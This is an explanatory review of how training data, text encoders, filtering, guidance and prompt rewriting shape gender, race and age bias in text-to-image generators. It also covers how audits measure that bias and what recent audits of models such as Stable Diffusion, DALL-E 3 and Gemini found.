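# How training data, text encoders and content filtering shape social bias in text-to-image models

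## How an image generator decides what a person looks like

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, generates an image from a written prompt. Most such models use diffusion, in which a neural network turns random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. Many prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse", ask for a person without stating the person's gender, race or age. Researchers call these prompts underspecified. The picture has to show somebody, so the model fills in what the prompt leaves out.

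A researcher can learn little about bias from one picture of a nurse, but much more from a hundred generated from the same prompt with different starting noise. Demographic skew is the gap between the groups shown in those pictures and a stated reference distribution, such as the actual nursing workforce or an even split. A stereotype is a link between a group and a role, trait, setting or visual cue that the prompt didn't ask for. If the hundred pictures include the right number of men, but every man is walking down a corridor with a tablet while the women smile at bedsides, the set has no gender skew but still contains a stereotype. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call the two problems representation bias and stereotyping bias in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. Gender and race here mean what a viewer or a classifier infers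 from the image, because the people shown are not real and have no actual identity.

### Images, captions and filters

The model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of captioned images. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, trained Google's Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION, a public collection scraped from the web. The captions were alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to their pictures. Developers have since relied less on alt text because it is often vague and sometimes wrong. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, kept half the original captions and replaced the rest with captions written by a vision-language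 model (a language model that also takes images as input). The Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, used GPT-4.1 to caption all of its roughly 800 million images, at an average of 109 words each.

How the model depicts a nurse could depend on who appears in the training images whose captions mention nurses, and on how much those captions say about them. If a picture of a young white woman is captioned "nurse at work", the model can connect her age, race and gender only with the word "nurse". If the caption is "a young woman in blue scrubs checks a patient's chart", the model can connect her age and gender with "young" and "woman" instead, and may associate them less strongly with "nurse".

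Before training, developers also filter the corpus. Esser and colleagues removed sexual content, images with low aesthetic scores and near-copies. *Lens* lists nine cleaning steps, including an aesthetic cut-off and a check that discards pictures whose average brightness is too low or too high. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes another, CLIP-filtering, which keeps only the image-caption pairs that a separate network, CLIP, scores as a good match. Any of these filters could select people by group, though no one designed them to. If an aesthetic scorer gives older faces lower scores, the cut-off would remove more pictures of older nurses. If CLIP rates a man in scrubs as a poor match for "nurse", CLIP-filtering would remove pictures of male nurses. A crude brightness threshold might remove more portraits of dark-skinned people than of light-skinned people.

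### Turning the prompt into numbers

When a user types "a photo of a nurse", a network called the text encoder first turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it and steers image generation. Words with similar meanings get nearby embeddings. The three families of encoder in use differ in what they were trained on.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Training moves each caption's embedding closer to the embedding of its own picture and away from those of the other pictures in the batch. After training on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, CLIP has an embedding of "nurse" that reflects what nurses tend to look like in those images. If those nurses are mostly women, the embedding may be closer to "woman" than to "man" before any image generator uses it.

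T5 is a language model that Google trained on text alone, by removing passages from web text and training the network to fill them in. Many sentences in that text refer to a nurse as "she", so T5 can learn to associate nursing with gender from pronouns, without any pictures. Saharia and colleagues point out that text-only corpora are far larger than collections of paired images and text, which was part of T5's appeal.

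The newest text encoders are large language models and vision-language models, the same kind of network that powers chatbots. Generators that use them are called LLM-conditioned models. These encoders have usually been through several rounds of training. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder first trains with a CLIP-style objective and is then joined to an existing language model, after which the combined model trains on answering questions about images. The result can contain associations from both text and pictures. The prompt can also come with added text. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that Qwen-Image wraps the user's words in a chat format that opens with a system prompt, a fixed instruction to the language model. The generator discards the embeddings of that instruction, but the instruction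 has already influenced how the encoder represents a word such as "nurse".

Developers usually freeze the text encoder, which means its weights stay fixed while the image-generating network learns. This saves computation, because they can compute each caption's embedding once and store it. But training on a carefully balanced image corpus then changes only how the rest of the model uses the encoder's associations, not the associations themselves.

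*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the overall shift in text encoders from CLIP to T5 to language models. FLUX.2, for example, uses a 24-billion-parameter Mistral vision-language model, according to its developer, Black Forest Labs (2025).

| Generator | Year | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP | Zeng and colleagues |
| Imagen | 2022 | T5 | Saharia and colleagues |
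| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | two CLIP encoders and T5 | Esser and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | Mistral-3 24B | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Lens | 2026 | GPT-OSS | *Lens* |
| i1 | 2026 | T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5 | Zeng and colleagues |

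SDXL and the first FLUX, two models that appear often in bias research, belong to the CLIP and T5 generation. Newer open models include Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026), and FLUX 3 Image Klein, released in October. The text encoder can now be much larger than the image generator. Lens, for example, pairs a 20-billion-parameter language model with a 3.8-billion-parameter image generator.

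### From noise to a nurse

The denoiser produces the image. To train it, developers take an image from the corpus, add a random amount of noise, and have the network predict the clean image from the noisy one and the caption's embedding. The further the prediction is from the original, the more they adjust the network's weights. Many newer models use a related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, twenty times by default in *Lens*. Most current models do all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression may lose details such as particular skin tones.

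A denoiser that had learned its training data perfectly would reproduce its proportions. If four in five nurses in the training images were women, four in five generated nurses would be women too. Real denoisers are imperfect and could make the split more even or more lopsided.

There is also a setting that pushes deliberately. Left alone, denoisers follow prompts rather loosely, so nearly all generators apply guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more strongly. Saharia and colleagues blanked out the caption for 10% of training examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with a caption and without. During generation it makes both predictions at every step, and the model combines them:

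guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number w is the guidance weight. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *Lens* sets w to 5, and Zeng and colleagues used 12 in their experiments.

To see why this might matter for the nurse, suppose a model shows women and men equally often without a prompt, but four women for every man when the prompt says "nurse". In an idealised version of guidance, guidance raises those odds to the power of w, so they become 16 to 1 at w = 2 and 1,024 to 1 at w = 5. Actual generators do not follow this arithmetic, because guidance acts on noisy, half-formed images and the network's predictions are only approximate, so the calculation gives a reason to suspect guidance but not an estimate of its effect.

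### Tuning for taste, and rewriting the prompt

After the main training, most developers tune the model towards images that people like. Esser and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of images in which one is preferred to the other. Others use a reward model, a network that scores images for quality or human preference. In *Lens*, GPT-4.1-mini scored 24 generated images for each prompt against a written list of criteria, and training shifted the generator towards the higher-scoring images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* mentions separate reward models for aesthetics and for portrait quality. If a reward model gives higher scores to young, light-skinned faces and the prompt specifies only "nurse", an image of a young, light-skinned nurse gets a higher reward even though other nurses would match the prompt equally well.

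The last component is a language model that many systems now use to expand the user's prompt before the text encoder receives it. *Lens* does this by default. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announcement lists "prompt upsampling" among the features of the company's paid service, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes an optional version for FLUX.2. The practice follows partly from training on long captions. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained this way do worse on short prompts, and that rewriting the prompt recovers much of the lost performance. For the nurse, this step may matter more than anything else in the pipeline, because it turns five words into a paragraph. If that paragraph begins "a woman in her thirties", the rewriter has settled the nurse's gender and roughly her age before the denoiser starts. Instructing the rewriter to vary the people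 it describes could increase diversity just as directly.

### Telling the causes apart

In the 2022 paper that introduced Imagen, Saharia and colleagues warned that both its training data and its text encoder could be sources of social bias. An audit of LAION-400M, one of their data sources, had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The text encoder had also been trained on uncurated web data, and so, they wrote, Imagen "inherits the social biases and limitations of large language models". They were also concerned that generative models may drop the rarer parts of their training data, which would worsen the bias. Their preliminary checks suggested that Imagen favoured lighter skin and, in pictures of professions, Western gender stereotypes. Partly for these reasons, they did not release the model to the public. They left a thorough analysis to future work and did not say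 how much of the bias came from the training data and how much from the encoder.

Three kinds of evidence, of unequal quality, bear on that question. Some researchers count the women among training images captioned "nurse" and among generated nurses, then repeat this for many occupations to see whether the two numbers are correlated. A correlation might mean that the corpus is responsible, but the text encoder was trained on much the same web data, so its associations would probably match the corpus even if the corpus had contributed nothing.

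Other studies compare finished models, such as SDXL and FLUX.2. These comparisons help people choose a model but are nearly useless for finding the cause of a bias, because the two models have different text encoders and denoisers, and developers also change captions, filters and tuning between releases. Zeng and colleagues describe the same problem in explaining differences in image quality. They say that developers combine many decisions in each model, and that the leading developers often keep their training data private.

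A controlled experiment changes one part of a model and holds the rest fixed. Only this design isolates a cause, because the altered part is the only difference that can explain a change larger than chance. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 such experiments, each altering a single choice in the same baseline model, and the Microsoft Lens Team trained four small generators that differed only in their language encoder. Both groups measured how well the models drew and followed prompts, but researchers could use the same design to measure how models depict people, such as nurses.

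Researchers can change guidance, system prompts and prompt rewriting on a finished model, so testing them takes little compute. Testing a new corpus, filter or text encoder generally means training the denoiser again, which takes much more. The experiments in *i1* took over 700,000 hours on Google's specialised chips, even though each run stopped at a quarter of the final model's low-resolution training.

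## How the gender, race and age of generated people are measured

Any claim about bias in generated images depends on counting the people in them. An auditor chooses prompts that don't specify gender, race or age, generates many images from each, labels the people by those traits and compares the totals with a reference distribution. The choices made at each step can change the result.

### Choosing prompts

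Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran a fairly typical audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion. For each of 20 occupations, they wrote five gender-neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a scientist" and "a headshot of a scientist". Each model generated 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 images across all four models.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used several prompt wordings because small changes can matter a great deal. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of a person", 55% of the people it generated were women. The share fell to 23% when they wrote "one person" instead of "a person". An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have reported either a nearly even split or a strong male skew.

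Gupta and Brown measure this sensitivity as the standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings. It averaged 9.6 percentage points for the oldest model and 13.3 for the newest. Some of that variation is chance. With 20 independent images per wording, an occupation with an 85% chance of a male image under every wording would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

Other auditors use more prompts and fewer images per prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. Some of their prompts describe an activity or setting. Others state one attribute ("an Asian CEO"), and for these they measured only the remaining attributes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, used 47,040 prompts with eight images each, and found that their scores hardly changed when they kept only one image per prompt.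 Using many prompts with few images each gives a precise average for a model but reveals little about any single occupation.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, prompted for a plain ID photo with a neutral expression. This makes faces easier to label but removes the backgrounds and poses in which stereotypes can appear.

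### Eighty-five men among a hundred scientists

Suppose 100 images of "a scientist" show 85 men and 15 women, a split near the mild end of the range Gupta and Brown found. How biased is the model?

A model that shows women in 15% of its images of scientists is 35 percentage points short of parity. It is 33 points short of US labour statistics, in which women hold 48% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences. But that category is very broad, and Gupta and Brown point out that women make up about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. If the images depict physicists, the shortfall is only 5 points. Their figure for "cleaner" is even less reliable because it averages janitors, 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, 89% of whom are women.

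To compare generated images with the training corpus, researchers must also count the people in the corpus. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found every caption containing a given word, kept the images that show only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. If women appeared in 30% of the corpus's scientist images, our model, at 15%, would have halved their share, which is bias amplification. If they appeared in 15%, the model would have matched its data, and if they appeared in 10%, it would have slightly reduced the skew.

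So the same 85 men can count as a large bias, a small one or none, depending on the reference. I doubt that any one reference is right for every purpose. Labour statistics help to judge whether the pictures misrepresent a profession, but only the training images can show whether the model exaggerated what it learned. Gupta and Brown call their comparison with the workforce an "amplification gap", but it is not evidence that the model exaggerated its training data.

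Workforce figures have other limits. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. Luo and colleagues use US statistics for occupations but world population figures for general prompts. The same share of Asian people could therefore count as too low for "an attractive person" and too high for "a nurse".

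Then there is sampling error, since another hundred images would not contain exactly 85 men. If p is the share of men and n the number of images, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an even split, this gives about ±10 points with 100 images and ±22 with 20. For our scientists, the margin at 100 images is ±7, so the model's underlying share of men is probably between 78% and 92%. That range rules out parity, the 48% workforce figure and a match with a corpus with 30% women, but not a match with physicists. If the auditor had found 17 men in only 20 images, the plausible range would be about 64% to 95%, too wide to tell whether the model had amplified the imbalance in that corpus.

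### Turning counts into scores

An auditor with hundreds of prompts needs a single number for each. Park and colleagues use a normalised fairness discrepancy score, which measures the distance from a uniform distribution:

score = ‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N)

Here p is the list of shares in the generated images, u is the list of equal shares and N is the number of categories. The numerator is the straight-line distance between p and u, found by squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. The denominator is the largest distance possible, so the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when everyone belongs to one group. For our scientists, both differences are 0.35, the distance is 0.495 and the maximum is 0.707, which gives a score of 0.70. Teo and colleagues leave out the denominator and would report 0.495 for the same images.

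Park and colleagues calculate the score for each prompt and then average the scores. With ten images per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator will rarely produce exactly five men and five women, so its average gender score would be about 0.25. With 100 images per prompt, it would be 0.08. Models can still be compared if each generates the same number of images, but a score of 0.25 from ten images per prompt may be due to chance rather than bias.

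Other groups use different formulas. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, measure diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, with the logarithm's base set to the number of categories so that an even split scores 1. Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences from the reference. Luo and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the generated and reference shares, add 1 and divide by 2. Applied to our 85 men and 15 women, the formulas give very different impressions:

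| Measure | Used by | Reference | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy, normalised | Park and colleagues | Even split | 0.70 | 0 is even, 1 is one group only |
| Distance of male share from 50% | Gupta and Brown | Even split | 35 points | 0 is even, 50 is one group only |
| Shannon entropy | Sambandham and Schön | Even split | 0.61 | 1 is even, 0 is one group only |
| Total variation distance | Mucher and colleagues | 48% women | 0.33 | 0 is a perfect match |
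| Rescaled cosine similarity | Luo and colleagues | 48% women | 0.92 | 1 is a perfect match |

The last of these needs particular care because even a set with no women would score 0.87. A small difference between two models' scores can therefore reflect a large difference in the people they show.

### Labelling the people

Few auditors label thousands of images by hand. Many use face classifiers, such as FairFace, which is built on the labelled face dataset of the same name, or DeepFace, an open-source toolkit. Others use CLIP to compare an image's embedding with those of phrases like "a man" and "a woman" and choose the closest. A newer option is to ask a vision-language model. Park and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, "What is the perceived gender of the main person in the image?", with male, female and unknown as the allowed answers.

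Three studies have tested such tools on generated images. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) and *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) specified the person's demographics in the prompt and checked whether the classifier's label matched. Luo and colleagues had ten people label 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

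| Tool | Gender | Race | Age | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.2 | | 70.7 | *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* |
| FairFace | 99.7 | 95.7 | | *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* |
| DeepFace | 81.3 | | 37.3 | *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* |
| DeepFace | 92.7 | 87.7 | | *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* |
| CLIP | 99.9 | 95.3 | | *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* |
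| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 | Luo and colleagues |
| InternVL, a vision-language model | 100 | 74.3 | 82.1 | Luo and colleagues |
| InternVL, after further training on FairFace images | 100 | 98.6 | 95.2 | Luo and colleagues |

The two figures for CLIP's accuracy on race differ by 24 points. Some of this gap may come from the categories used. Luo and colleagues separate East Asian from South Asian people, while the other test leaves out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Prompts that name a race may also produce faces whose race is unusually easy to classify. Gender is the easiest attribute to label, provided the auditor avoids the weaker tools. Age is the hardest, and age results from DeepFace or unmodified CLIP are very unreliable.

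The choice of judge can change which model appears more biased. Park and colleagues repeated their measurements with other vision-language models as judges. With InternVL3, SANA, an LLM-conditioned model, had a higher bias score than FLUX.1 Kontext (0.862 versus 0.842). With GPT-4o, SANA had the lower score (0.859 versus 0.886).

*EquiSteer* (2026) describes a good way to check a classifier against human judgement. Two people labelled 600 images without seeing the classifier's answers, and could mark an image as uncertain. The researchers then checked GPT-4o against those labels and used it to check CLIP on a much larger set. They wanted to know whether CLIP's errors skewed the measured gap in one direction, which matters more than their number.

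Vision-language models are less reliable on subtler stereotypes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but at only 0.51 to 0.60 for the remaining categories. Even for race, individual ratings could differ widely. People rated a picture of someone driving a golf cart on a resort path 4.25 on average, while Qwen3-VL rated it 0.

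### When people disagree about race

Accuracy only makes sense if there is a right answer. Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers to label perceived gender and race for almost 200 million person detections in LAION-400M. They then asked two people to label 648 of the images, chosen to cover all the classifier's categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would happen by chance:

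kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On race, the kappa between the two people was 0.654, and the average between a person and the classifier was 0.638, so the classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The people and the classifier also had trouble with similar distinctions, such as those between White, Latino and Middle Eastern people and between East and Southeast Asian people. A better classifier could do little about this, because people do not agree on the correct labels.

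The race classifier scored 87.4% on its own test set. Girrbach and colleagues built that set from images on which three vision-language models already agreed, so the human check is a harder and more informative test.

Gender was much easier to label. The classifier and the human raters never gave opposite labels, male and female, to the same person in the 648 images. They disagreed mainly about whether to give a label. When a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing, while the raters chose "unclear".

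Mucher and colleagues found something similar with generated images. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, as a classifier and compared its labels with those of two team members on a sample of 300 images. For race, kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, a multi-rater version of kappa was only 0.463. Gemini often classified people as Hispanic when the human raters considered them White, so the results for Hispanic people are the least trustworthy in the audit.

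### Correcting for classifier error

A mostly accurate classifier can still distort a ratio. If it labels 95% of men and 95% of women correctly, it will count 81 or 82 men among our scientists instead of 85, because it mislabels more men as women than women as men. Equal error rates shift the count towards an even split, which makes a skewed model look fairer than it is, while unequal error rates can shift the count in either direction.

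Teo and colleagues worked out a correction. Let p be the true share of women, a the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly and b the probability that it labels a man correctly. The measured share combines the women it recognises with the men it mistakes for women:

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Solving for p gives the corrected share:

corrected share = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a − (1 − b))

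To test the correction for classifier error, researchers had people label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older kind of image generator, and 64.2% were labelled as women. With a classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, the measured share was 61.0% before correction and 63.8% after. With a weaker classifier, it was 53.2%, close to parity, before correction and 63.6% after. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, the share of women was 20.3% using CLIP, 18.7% after correction and 18.6% by hand count.

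With a good classifier, the error is around 2 or 3 points, which is too small to overturn a finding that women are underrepresented by 33 points. The error matters more for research on reducing bias. Teo and colleagues cite published methods that reported improvements of between 0.32% and 2.35% over earlier ones, smaller than the measurement error they found in the same kind of set-up.

Weaker classifiers can distort the results more, and Gupta and Brown used one, DeepFace. It labelled between 97% and 100% of their generated programmers as men, so it can't often have mistaken men for women. If it made many errors, they must mostly have been women labelled as men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reported an accuracy of 81% for DeepFace. If half the people in that test were women and DeepFace labelled every man correctly, it would have recognised only about 63% of the women. At that rate,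 15 women counted among our scientists would really be 24, and the share of women that Gupta and Brown counted among the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 3 would rise from 58% to about 93%.

One of the study's authors checked 50 images by eye and found that DeepFace was wrong on only two. But a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, and this one probably contained few women. I would trust the finding that generated scientists are mostly men, but be more cautious about how many men the study found in occupations dominated by women.

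The correction can handle more than two categories by using a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. It still needs true labels, which may not exist for race, where careful people often disagree.

### Measuring bias without counting people

Some methods avoid labelling the generated people altogether. Association tests measure how close a word such as "scientist" is to each gender in a model's embeddings. Girrbach and colleagues use this formula for CLIP:

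association = (mean similarity to images of women − mean similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of all those similarities

Similarity is cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose "scientist" has an average similarity of 0.20 to a set of images of women and 0.22 to a set of images of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The score is −1, or one standard deviation towards men. The test doesn't require generated images, so researchers can apply it to a text encoder before anyone has trained a denoiser. Someone still has to sort the comparison images by gender, and the results vary with the images chosen.

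Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, avoid sorting images by gender by generating the comparison images from prompts such as "an image of a woman" and taking the gender from the prompt. They calculate four differences in mean similarity, without dividing by the standard deviation. Two compare generated images of an occupation with the images of men and women and with gendered words, and the other two compare the occupation prompt with the same images and words. The overall score is the sum of the four differences, and a positive score means closer to men. DALL-E 2 scored 0.05 for "engineer" and −0.10 for "nurse".

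They also try to isolate the contribution of the diffusion process by taking the difference between the absolute values of the image-only and text-only scores. Another ratio, which they call bias amplification, divides the sum of the two mixed image-text scores by twice the text-only score. This ratio can be very large simply because the text-only score is near zero, which is probably why gymnastics scored 26.

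All these numbers come from CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP associates hospitals with women, a picture of a male nurse in a hospital may score as more feminine than a person would judge it. A score of −0.10 also cannot be converted into a number of women.

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) wrote prompts in sets of three that were identical except for a word such as "person", "woman" or "man", and generated all three images from the same starting noise. They then measured whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one. In one test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral prompt embeddings had a similarity of 0.909 to the feminine version and 0.931 to the masculine one. After denoising, the figures were 0.770 and 0.798. The differences are small, but they were in the same direction in all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested. Because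 the method compares whole images, including objects and layout, it can detect stereotypes that counting the men and women shown would miss. However, an image may resemble the masculine version because of its composition, regardless of who is in it.

### Occupations, places and surnames as proxies for race

The audit by Mucher and colleagues adds places and surnames to the usual occupation prompts. It used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, in prompts such as "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Chen". Three models each generated 100 images per prompt. No prompt mentions race, but the US census provides a racial distribution for each occupation, place and surname, which can be compared with the images.

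They borrowed the idea from US anti-discrimination law, where courts have accepted ethnic names, neighbourhoods and similar proxies as evidence in employment, lending and voting cases. They hope that schools and other public bodies can use such audits without setting racial targets, which could be unconstitutional. The proxies replace race only in the prompt. Gemini still labels the race of each generated person, so the classification problems remain.

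The method can show whether a model adapts to context, which a single generic prompt cannot. A model that made 13% of people Black whatever the prompt might look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about Baltimore. But a close match to the census isn't necessarily desirable, because matching it on "Chen" requires a model to infer race from a surname, which is also a kind of stereotyping. Mucher and colleagues do not treat the census as a target either. They note that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and leave the institution using the audit to decide whether images should reflect that.

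They add two measures that do not depend on a demographic reference. One is skin tone. A network finds the visible skin in each picture, and software averages its colour and records the lightness on a scale from 0 to 100. Shadows and lighting can distort the result, but it captures variation that race labels miss. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the model furthest from the census distribution, had the most diverse skin tones.

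The other measure is a homogeneity gap, the average similarity between images within a group minus the average similarity between groups. A head count would not detect a model that generates the right number of Black people but gives them nearly the same face. Some of these comparisons rest on few images. Imagen 4 Fast, for example, produced only 40 in the darkest range of skin tones.

### Objections to the categories

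Nearly all of these audits sort people into two genders and a few races. One objection to using only two genders is that it leaves out non-binary people and treats appearance as identity. Luo and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell from a picture that someone is non-binary. Sambandham and Schön add that no suitable datasets or classifiers exist. Girrbach and colleagues stress that their labels record only how people appear, and recommend that future image collections let people state their own identity.

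These replies work better for generated people, who have no identity that a label could get wrong, than for the real people in LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues release their labels for the real people only on request, for research on bias. Even for generated people, binary gender labels have a drawback, because a model that never shows anyone who looks androgynous can still get a perfect score for gender.

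Race is harder to defend as a visual category because it has no scientific definition and its boundaries differ between countries. Mucher and colleagues accept this, but argue that racial categories matter politically and socially in the United States, and that labelling pictures to investigate a model is legally different from classifying people to distribute benefits. Viewers will notice if a model shows nearly every lawyer as white, even if "white" is poorly defined.

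Auditors disagree about which categories to include. Luo and colleagues leave out Hispanic people because they vary so much in appearance that a classifier would have to rely on stereotypes. Mucher and colleagues include them because they are a large part of the US population, and get unreliable labels as a result. Sambandham and Schön chose their four racial categories partly because their classifier handles them well. Choosing categories this way makes the numbers more accurate, but the audit cannot detect whether a model hardly ever shows people from the groups left out.

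## What audits of recent image generators find

In 2026, most image generators still show a narrow range of people when the prompt doesn't specify who they should be. The people are mostly white, mostly young and unusually good-looking. Gender varies more, with some models showing more men and others more women.

### Gender

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, from version 1.5 (2022) to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024). Men appear in 76.4% of their 8,000 images. Even in the ten occupations they class as historically female, such as nurse, librarian and hair stylist, 57.6% of the images show men. The table shows, in percentage points, how far women's share of the images falls below their share of the US workforce, and the average distance from an even split between men and women.

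| Model | Images showing men | Shortfall of women, all 20 occupations | Shortfall, ten historically female occupations | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

Across all 20 occupations, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 31 points on average. The paper's headline range of 20 to 46 points mixes these averages with those for the historically female occupations alone, where SDXL's shortfall was 46 points. On both measures, SDXL did worse than version 1.5, and version 3 did better than either model.

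Nearly all of the recovery took place in historically female jobs, where the share of men fell from 65.5% with SDXL to 45.2% with version 3. In historically male jobs, it fell only from about 96.5% to 95%. The share of men among pilots rose to 98% in version 3, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier models.

This pattern explains why the last column shows version 3 closer to the workforce than version 1.5 but no closer to an even split. The workforce is heavily segregated by gender, so a model that shows more women as nurses and preschool teachers moves closer to the labour statistics but, once women pass 50%, further from an even split.

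DeepFace probably counted some women as men, which would make the shortfalls look larger than they are. Gupta and Brown also ran every model at 512 × 512 pixels. SDXL normally generates images at 1,024 × 1,024, so the lower resolution may have changed who appeared in its images and affected these numbers.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* reports a similar male skew in Midjourney, a closed commercial model, and a large effect of prompt wording. The prompts covered 67 occupations, each once by name and once by a description of the role. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when it described the work. With only one image per prompt, the results are weak evidence about any single occupation, but part of the overall skew seems to depend on the job title.

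Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, left occupations out altogether. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". The two models had opposite defaults. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's people, and at least 86% under every wording. GPT Image showed men in 70.6% of its images overall, but the share depended heavily on the prompt:

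| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images per cell, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Balestrio also used DeepFace, but if DeepFace mistakes women for men more often than the reverse, Gemini's skew towards women is even stronger than measured.

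Two audits found opposite gender biases in OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, generated pictures of Finnish occupations in March and April 2024. Men appeared in 272 of DALL·E 3's 311 usable images. For jobs in which over 90% of workers in Finland are women, fewer than half of its images showed women. Ideogram 1.0, another generator given the same occupations, showed women in 53% of images. But Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E 3 showed far more women than men in most of their tests, including one in which every data scientist was a woman.

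Prompt rewriting could explain the conflict. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI changed their prompts before generating the images, and they suggest that this caused the female skew. Leppälampi and colleagues reached DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, so the generator may not have received their wording either. If the rewriting differed between the two tests, the same generator could have produced both results, but neither team tested this.

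### Race

Mucher and colleagues compared images from three models with US census data by occupation, place and surname. The table gives the total variation distance between the two. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census.

| Distance from the census | FLUX.1 Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
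| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |

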